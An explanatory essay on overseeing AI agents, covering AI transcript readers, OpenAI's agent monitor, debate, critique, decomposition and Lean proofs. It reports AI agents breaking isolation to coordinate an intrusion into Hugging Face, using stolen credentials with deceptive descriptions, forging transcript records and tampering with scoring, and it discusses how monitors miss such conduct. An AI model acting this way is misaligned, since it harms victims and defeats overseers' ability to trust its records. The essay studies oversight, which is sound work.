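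The first mistake may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed attempts to fix software and restarted the agent many times from different points in each to see where its chance of success fell. They then asked four models to mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step where it fell most. Shen and colleagues also tested ten of a human engineer's labels, and the chance of success didn't fall at five of them.

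They also mixed in ten successful runs to see whether the readers would flag them.

| Reader | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human engineer | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the table, missed almost no failures but flagged most of the successes too, so an expert who relied on it would have to read nearly everything. Claude Opus 5.5 tended to miss more failures and flag fewer successes, but the transcripts were presented to it differently, so the comparison isn't exact. There were also only ten successful runs, and some flags on them may be fair, because an agent can make a mistake and later repair it.

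A second model may not catch what the first one missed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so using both adds little. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked the same step on only 21 of the runs.

An AI reader can also be consistent and still miss important failures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a model judged 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations that people also examined, the agent changed a customer's record when the rules forbade it, for example by cancelling a flight that the customer wasn't entitled to cancel. The model approved at least ten of these conversations. They ended politely, and their tone didn't suggest a problem.

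A stronger model still approved six of the 11. When given the company's rules, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the agent changed a record with whether it should have. But the program used the benchmark's answers about which requests called for a change, and a real company would rarely have those in advance.

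### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it uses AI readers to monitor its own coding agents. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which safety and security teams reviewed. Many of these alerts occurred because staff had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

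A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can examine carefully. The rate is at most one alert per 10,000 transcripts, at least 100 times lower than the 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example. So volume is almost no longer a problem for the people who handle these alerts. But any monitor can produce few alerts if its threshold is high enough, so the number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

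OpenAI's main evidence on this point is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with some they hadn't. This comparison is a useful minimum test because it could have shown that the monitor missed incidents obvious enough for employees to notice, and such a monitor would be hard to trust with subtler ones.

Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If one method finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂, and m cases turn up in both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. When the monitor has flagged everything that employees reported, m equals n₂, so the estimated total is n₁, the number the monitor found, which taken at face value would imply that it missed nothing.

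The estimate is valid only if employees are as likely to report a case the monitor missed as one it caught. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct, but it is conspicuous in only 100. The monitor flags only those 100, and employees report 20 of them. The monitor has flagged every reported case, so the formula estimates a total of 100 cases. The true total is 1,000, and the monitor's sensitivity is 10%.

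Employees and monitors probably notice many of the same things, such as an agent that announces it is working around a restriction. An agent that quietly weakens a test while finishing its task gives the employee little reason to complain. The deliberate provocations could reveal more about missed cases, because staff know what they tried. But estimating sensitivity requires knowing how many attempts they made, how hard the attempts were to detect, and how many set off an alert.

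### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI, and Redwood Research provided a third. They spent six days there over three visits.

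For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched the test's transcripts for the name of the message board and supplied 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. This gave them about 1,300 in all, many of them several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. At ordinary reading speed, a million tokens would take a person about 50 hours, so three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read perhaps one long transcript in full.

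So the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and many of these agents directed others. This used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided for free. The AI readers sorted the messages, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote more reports than the investigators could read, totaling well over a thousand pages. These reports were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

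They could check fairly directly whether the collection was complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the collection captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself. This check doesn't measure how well the AI readers understood the transcripts.

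METR reports that one AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators didn't notice either mistake for some time, and they expect that others remain. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, but the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

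GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. An AI reader that runs on the same model as the agents it examines may share their blind spots, and in the worst case might cover for them.

The results also depended heavily on the rubric's definitions, so the figures mean little without them. One AI reader looked for agents that were interested in tampering with their own transcripts and found that at least 20% were. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the test's scoring.

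About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false record of what an agent had done. The AI readers found 96 such transcripts but missed several others that the investigators knew of. All the false records the investigators saw were small experiments and easy to recognise. They couldn't rule out subtler ones, because a successful forgery might leave no sign in the transcript. A better reader wouldn't solve this if it had only the transcript to go on. The message board helped because the investigators could compare it with the transcripts, although they couldn't entirely rule out that agents had altered it too.

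METR is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without those readers. The volume of transcripts limited the investigators' oversight, so they used AI readers whose competence was in doubt. This gave them a useful account of the incident but created a new problem of checking the readers' work.

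### When the expert can't judge the flag

The company catches a flaw only if the AI reader flags the transcript and the expert then recognises the flaw. If the reader's sensitivity is s and the expert recognises a share d of the flaws in flagged transcripts, the company catches s × d of all flaws. In the earlier model, an expert in her own field found 82% of flaws in an hour per transcript, while a reviewer with a low detection ceiling found 17%. With a reader that flags 90% of flawed transcripts, the company would catch 74% of flaws with the expert and 15% with the other reviewer. A perfect reader would raise the second figure only to 17%, unless its explanations helped the reviewer see flaws she would otherwise miss.

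When engineers can't judge some transcripts, they also mismeasure the reader's accuracy. Suppose 100 transcripts are flawed, 30 of them in signing routines that the company's engineers can't judge. The engineers label only the other 70 as flawed. A reader that flags 90% of each group correctly flags 27 of the signing-routine transcripts, but the engineers count all 27 as false alarms. If they then revise the rubric until those flags disappear, the reader's measured accuracy will improve even though it now misses 27 more flawed transcripts.

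Some flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. Mohl and colleagues' AI readers found several problems that the human reviewers could hardly have found on their own, such as answers in a plotting script. Once someone knows where to look, a few lines of code are enough to confirm the problem. An AI reader saves experts the most time on flaws like these, as long as tests with planted examples show that it can find them and it raises few enough false alarms to check.

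For the signing routine, the company could have its AI reader flag every transcript in which an agent wrote cryptography. This is easier than deciding whether the cryptography is sound, because the AI only has to recognise the subject. If it flagged 30 of the 1,000 transcripts each week, a cryptographer could read them all in 30 hours. The engineer's team would no longer need to notice that a transcript was beyond them, though someone would still have to think of adding cryptography to the list of subjects to flag.

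## Do critique, debate and decomposition save time or supply skill?

A company that has web engineers but no cryptographer can ask AI systems to help an engineer judge its signing code. With critique, a model tells the engineer what is wrong with the code. With debate, two models argue over whether it is sound. With decomposition, a person or a model splits the question into smaller ones that the engineer can answer. Each method still leaves her something to judge, and what is left determines whether the method can help when she lacks the skill or only when she lacks time.

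### Critique

A model critiques a transcript by writing a specific claim about it, for example that a certain line draws the secret number from an uneven source and so exposes the private key. The engineer then decides whether the claim is true. This saves time when checking the claim is quicker than finding the flaw.

A critique can also make up for missing knowledge if the flaw is hard to notice but easy to confirm. The engineer would never have thought to check whether the source is uneven, but once the model says it is, she can confirm it with a statistical test. Whether the unevenness exposes the key is a question of cryptography, and unless she can run a published attack on the signatures, she has to trust the model's answer. Confirming one claim also gives her little information about the flaws the model missed.

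*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early set of critics that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code.

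The critics sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. So even in 2024, the contractors contributed mainly by rejecting the critic's false claims.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested AI critics on scientific papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors that researchers had planted in them. All the models together caught 83.3%, because the others caught some errors that GPT-5.5 missed. Human reviewers still wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall contribution.

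*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found a similar division of labour when it compared four Claude agents with human reviewers on 72 statistical analyses of data over time. The agents were good at catching programming errors and invalid methods that people often overlooked. The paper suggests that people may not have had time to find the programming errors. But the agents were worse at interpreting results and at criticism that depended on knowing the field, so an engineer who lacks that knowledge can't count on a critic to supply it.

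Checking critiques also takes expert time. The 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some written by people and some by AI, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism and nearly six hours per paper. The criticisms were often worth checking, since those from the best AI reviewer scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But different AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers, so a second AI critic may add less than a second person would.

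### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses an AI critic on every pull request in its internal repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which developers normally review before accepting it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) justifies the system by the volume of AI-written code, which quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Maja Trębacz (2025) explains that the critic comments on each change and the developer decides what to do. Over 80% of developers' reactions to the comments are positive.

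The team found that the reviewer did much better when it could read the whole repository than when it saw only the changed lines. They also had to decide how much it should report. When they asked GPT-5 for every possible issue, it caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms than when they asked only for serious bugs that a developer would want to fix.

Trębacz's rule is that a comment should save more than it costs. If p is the chance that the comment is right, B the cost of the bug it would prevent, v the cost of checking it and W the damage done by a wrong comment, the rule is

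pB > v + (1 − p)W

Suppose a comment about a bug has a 50% chance of being right and takes an hour to check, at $100 an hour. Even if a wrong comment did no other damage, the comment would be worth making only if the bug would cost more than $200.

The checking time v can be longer than it looks. Several times, Trębacz at first dismissed a comment that Codex, OpenAI's coding system, had made on her own code, then found after an hour of close study that it was right. By the unlimited-time test she lacked time, because she needed no new expertise to see the bug. A developer who stopped after ten minutes would have rejected a correct comment. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also found checking hard, because they hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it.

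The security engineer needs an hour to review a whole transcript, so a critique like this one, which also takes an hour to use, would save her no time on it. It could still help her choose which transcript to review.

Trębacz warns that developers may come to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe. She had begun to see this but didn't yet consider it a large problem. The reviewer and the coding agent are also parts of the same model, which could learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag.

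### Help that makes people worse

*Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk about an AI fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind, describes how average accuracy can hide harm: people may do better overall with an assistant's help, but worse than they would alone on the questions it gets wrong. The talk gave no figures, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people are 70% accurate alone. With an assistant that is right 85% of the time, they are 90% accurate when it is right and 40% accurate when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 82.5%, but their accuracy on the questions the assistant gets wrong falls by 30 points.

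A later study by the same group, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of presenting the assistant's work. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. Choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was also more accurate than using either alone.

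This favours giving the security engineer a critique that includes the uneven numbers over one that only calls the routine insecure. But evidence helps her only as far as she can interpret it. If she can't, she is deferring to the model. That may be sensible if the model is reliable, but her approval then adds no independent check.

### Settling a long task by checking one step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that developers train copies of a model to argue for opposing answers and raise the arguments that should help a judge choose between them. The opposing copy can reply to a critic's false claim, so the judge doesn't have to refute it alone.

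*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. One model writes it and another looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the writer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company's servers run a different version. A person can now settle the debate by checking which version the servers run, without reading the rest of the pull request.

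Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that a judge can save this much work in general. In the simplest form of their method, the debate has three stages:

1. Debater A does the task and writes out every step.
2. Debater B accepts the result or points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A wins.

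Debater A does the task in steps, and debater B chooses a step for the judge to check. An honest B can find any mistake by redoing the work, and if there is none, the judge will find nothing wrong with whichever step B chooses. The judge makes the same number of judgements whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater also does little more work than the task requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

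*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. If the task is a chain of s simple logical operations, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits of information. For a million operations that is about 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the operation in dispute, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. This calculation assumes all-powerful debaters, and reading a bit is much easier than judging a step of real work.

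The 2023 theorems apply only to work that a person could verify by reading the whole transcript, and they treat that person's judgement of each step as the standard of correctness. They therefore address only the time that checking takes. Debate of this kind would help the engineer with the web code, which she can judge but has no time to read. With the signing routine, B could point to the call to the random-number function and she might still see nothing wrong with it.

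People also disagree about single steps, so the 2023 paper extends the method to uncertain judgements. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a clear flaw in its method. A has to predict what share of people would agree that the flaw exists, say three-quarters. If B objects, human raters vote on that study, and A wins if the result is close enough to its prediction.

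The number of votes doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small changes in individual judgements can affect the final answer. Even with K = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step. This number comes from a proof written with little effort to keep it small, so a practical version could probably use far fewer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar savings with one AI system that has to prove its answer to the judge, instead of two that argue.

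### When neither side can find the flaw

The simple form of debate requires A to write out its work in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impractical because a capable model may do in one step what a person can follow only as a long series of steps. If a task takes the model 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps.

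In recursive debate, the debaters expand only the steps they disagree about. Debater A writes 1,000 steps, and debater B disputes one. A expands that step into 1,000 smaller ones, and B disputes one of those. The judge checks only that last step, which is small enough for a human to judge, and A has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. This could help a judge who lacks skill as well as time, because the debaters break a step she can't judge into steps she can.

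Debate works only if the opposing debater can tell which step of an argument to dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates between people, dishonest debaters often built arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

A simple example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below a certain point and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater might have to factor the number to say which, and that is impractical for a number this large. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and the honest debater still won't know which of them contains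 a factor.

The judge sees a long argument in which any step she checks is almost certainly right. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking ten at random gives her a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks much the same, and a dishonest debater can attack it by insisting it contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw, or the argument would still hold with a few flaws.

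More time per step or more skill at judging single steps wouldn't help the judge, because the honest debater lacks the ability to find the flaw.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, removes the dishonest debater's advantage by changing which debater has to find the error. Debater A splits its claim into parts, and debater B estimates the probability that each part is true. A then has to choose a part that B has misjudged and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach a question that a person can answer. A's reward increases with the size of the error it exposes.

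Suppose A has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither A nor B can tell which it is. B gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. A has to pick one claim, which is probably true, so B's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If A does the same in the next round, the error is about 0.01, so A gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't find.

The disadvantage is that an honest A can lose. B can give low probabilities to many of A's claims, and if the conclusion needs all of them, A's correct argument looks weak. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest A can win therefore covers only stable arguments. In a stable argument, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

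The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, which gives a ρ of 4. By contrast, a program with ten parts may be insecure if any one of them is bad. Suppose exactly one part is bad, and it could be any of the ten. Each part then has only a 10% chance of being bad, but the program is certain to be insecure, so ρ is 10. The method saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, so it suits conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence better than those that one mistake can overturn.

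Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that A could support its code with many tests, so that its case doesn't depend on any single test. When A can't find a stable argument, the method rejects A's answer even if that answer is correct. The guarantee is also new and purely mathematical. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 revision corrects by defining stability differently.

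### Judges without the text and judges without the knowledge

In many experiments on debate, the judge hasn't read the text that the questions are about. Most of the main experiments use QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories, and let only the debaters read the story. A judge who had the story and half an hour to read it wouldn't need a debate, so success in this setting shows that debate can replace reading.

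Barnes and Christiano's physics debates come closer to testing whether debate helps judges who lack knowledge. Debaters had to justify their answers in steps a layperson could follow, but an expert's reasons often don't come in such steps. Obfuscated arguments caused trouble in these debates. The two kinds of experiment differ in their rules, questions and debaters, so they don't prove that debate is better at saving time than at supplying skill. A direct test would show the same debates to two groups of judges: experts who can't see the text and non-experts who can.

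*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to oversight as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen grows. It measures general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A model with a 400-point lead should win ten out of 11 comparisons. Fourteen models played four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other side tried to stop it.

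In the debate game, two models argued for three rounds in front of a judge model, which couldn't see the source article if there was one. More capable judges did better on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and has no article to withhold. They also did better on QuALITY and on a set of logic puzzles, but only barely better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. More capable debaters were no better at winning. The experiments used only 20 questions from each collection, and none varied how much time the judge had.

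The backdoor game separates the two limits more cleanly, because the overseer could read all the code. One model altered a program so that it passed its normal tests but failed on a chosen input, and another model had to spot the change. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked, and those working backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones from less capable attackers.

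From these games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight when the overseen model has a 400-point lead.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

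Debate looks about five times as effective as code review, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. As the gap grows further, the estimate for debate settles at about 50%, which means debate no longer helps.

The estimates also go beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so no pair had a 400-point gap. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results and extended them, assuming that performance wouldn't level off. They also let the overseer work through a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They chose the number of links that gave the best chance of success. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The figures are best read as a warning that success at a small gap may not last at a large one.

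### Splitting a task into smaller judgements

OpenAI tested decomposition on whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections and then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the whole book. The summaries were usually sensible, and about 5% matched the quality of human ones.

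A rough calculation shows how much reading this can save. At 250 words a minute, a person would take 6.7 hours to read a 100,000-word novel. Suppose the model cuts the novel into 100 sections of 1,000 words and summarises each in 100 words. It then combines these in groups of ten to make ten 100-word summaries, and combines those into a final summary of the same length. To check the final summary against the ten below it, a person reads 1,100 words, which takes under five minutes.

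| What the person checks | Reading time |
|---|---|
| The final summary against the ten below it | 4 minutes |
| The top two levels | 48 minutes |
| The final summary against the whole book | 6.7 hours |
| Every summary at every level | 8.1 hours |

Checking everything takes longer than reading the novel. The method saves time only if the person trusts most of the lower summaries or checks just a sample of them. It can also divide the work among many people, so that no one has to read the whole novel. Most people who could judge a summary could also read the novel, so this experiment is about saving time.

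The same method can help someone who lacks competence. The engineer can't tell whether the signing routine is secure, but she can find the function that supplies the secret number. She can then check whether the function's documentation guarantees that every value is equally likely, and whether the signature scheme's specification requires it. If the specification requires it and the documentation doesn't guarantee it, she has found a problem in code she would otherwise have approved. She can do this without understanding the cryptography because whoever wrote the questions supplied that knowledge.

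This takes her much longer than it would take an expert. Suppose a full check of one routine takes 60 such questions at ten minutes each. She would need 300 hours to check the 30 signing transcripts that the AI reader flags each week, which is the work of seven or eight engineers. A cryptographer could read them all in 30 hours. The company now needs less expertise but many more hours of review. That can be a good trade, since web engineers are easier to hire than cryptographers, and it may be the only option if no expert can judge the work directly.

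*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that human judgement and an AI's work are both computations, so a version of the AI's work that people can follow should exist and shouldn't be astronomically longer. But it can still be far too long for people to check. Checking the million human-sized steps in the earlier example, at one minute each, would take one person more than eight working years. Recursive debate is meant to let people skip most of those steps, which is why obfuscated arguments matter so much.

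### When the parts do not add up

Decomposition fails if the list of questions is incomplete. If nobody asks about the random-number function, the engineer can answer the other questions correctly and still approve the flawed routine. She can't easily notice the gap, because that requires the knowledge the list was supposed to replace.

Small errors also accumulate. If she answers each of 60 questions correctly 99% of the time, and her errors are independent, she has a 55% chance of getting all of them right. Having a second person answer each question would reduce the errors but double the hours.

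Some flaws are visible only when parts are examined together. Two functions may each sign messages correctly but use the same secret number, which in some signature schemes is enough to expose the private key. Reviewers who each see only one function will both approve. Summaries can fail in the same way. A summary of a detective novel may drop a remark from chapter two because it seems trivial, though it turns out to matter in chapter thirty.

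Some knowledge may not break down into steps that outsiders can check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly confident in an answer but can't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify. Experts may rely on concepts they trust from long experience, and a model that has learned from far more examples could have many such concepts. Barnes and Christiano also think obfuscated arguments may limit decomposition as much as they limit debate, because a model can split a false claim into parts that each look plausible.

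### The methods and the two limits

The table compares these methods with the AI readers of the previous section. The entries for debate rest mainly on theory.

| Method | What the overseer must still judge | Does it save time? | Does it make up for missing competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reader | Each flagged transcript | Yes, if it raises few false alarms | No, but it can send work to a specialist |
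| Critique | Whether each claimed flaw is real | Yes, if a claim is quicker to check than the flaw is to find | Only for flaws that she can confirm once she knows about them |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One disputed step | Yes | No |
| Recursive debate | One human-sized step | Yes, if the honest debater can locate the flaw | Yes, on the same condition |
| Prover-estimator debate | One human-sized question | Yes, if the argument is stable | Yes, on the same condition |
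| Decomposition | The parts, and whether they cover the whole | Yes, if she can leave most parts unchecked | Yes, if she can judge the parts and they add up, but it may take many more hours |

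## What can replace expert judgement of the output?

Critique, debate and decomposition all require a person to judge some part of the work. When nobody available can judge even the parts, or there are far too many of them, people can judge something other than the output. They can write down the output's requirements and have a program check them, label easier cases for a model to learn from, or train narrow AI overseers whose findings are easy to confirm.

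### Proofs that a machine can check

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, people can rely on it without understanding it.

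Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 working years just to read it. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through Lean's checker and said it had "full confidence" in it. Lean has had bugs, but its kernel has been written in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in every version.

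OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how much easier it is to check a result that has a formal proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave roughly 4,000 problems to a model it had not yet released, which produced the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

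For the other results, a specialist has to follow the written argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

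These manuscripts may run into both limits. Each field has too few specialists to read them all quickly, and another mathematician said that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. It's unclear whether the colleague needed more time, more knowledge or a better-written paper.

A Lean proof can leave much less to read. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library. Someone who knows the subject and can read Lean could compare those nine lines with the manuscript's claim, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

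None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Three cases are too few to compare error rates, and sound arguments may have been easier to formalise. But Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a sign error.

### Is the formal statement the right one?

Lean can check that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people wanted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several ways a statement can differ from what was wanted: a definition may be wrong, an assumption may be missing, or the conditions may be impossible to meet. For example, the statement "every even prime greater than two is divisible by seven" is true because there are no such primes.

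In OpenAI's release, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had it didn't state the paper's main result, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on a social network for mathematicians. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who assumed that any main result with Lean code was proved would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

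Experts can also disagree about which statement would count as a solution, and running the checker again can't settle that. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of physics that has a million-dollar prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post sharply critical of the announcement, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes.

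A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for this and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true, but the Lean proof does not show whether the original argument was right.

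Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader can therefore use the Lean proof to find out whether the theorem is true, but has to check any step they want to reuse from the paper.

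A careful human check covers the definitions behind a theorem as well as the theorem itself. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a long proof in quantum computing theory. Automatic checks confirmed that the proof had no unfinished steps and used only standard axioms. These checks matter because Lean has a placeholder that lets a proof compile with a step missing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for using it. The project team and an author of the original paper then read the main theorem and every definition it relied on, down to Lean's basic building blocks.

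AI can help compare formal statements with the informal ones they are meant to express, but not reliably enough to do it alone. *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI audit that caught 77.7% of the inconsistent statements in one test. At that rate, it would miss about eight of the 38 mismatches in OpenAI's release.

### Judging the rules instead of each change

The same problem arises with code. Suppose the company proves that every signature its signing routine produces will verify. The flawed routine would pass this test, so the specification also has to require that every value of the secret number is equally likely. Someone who understands cryptography has to know to add that requirement.

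The company would then need a cryptographer to write and check the specification instead of reading every transcript. Reading the 30 signing transcripts that the AI reader flags takes her 30 hours a week. If she spent 60 hours on a specification that a program could check automatically, she would make up the time in two weeks. She could also set a simpler rule that all signing must go through one approved library. A program can check which library the code calls, so the web engineers don't have to judge any cryptography.

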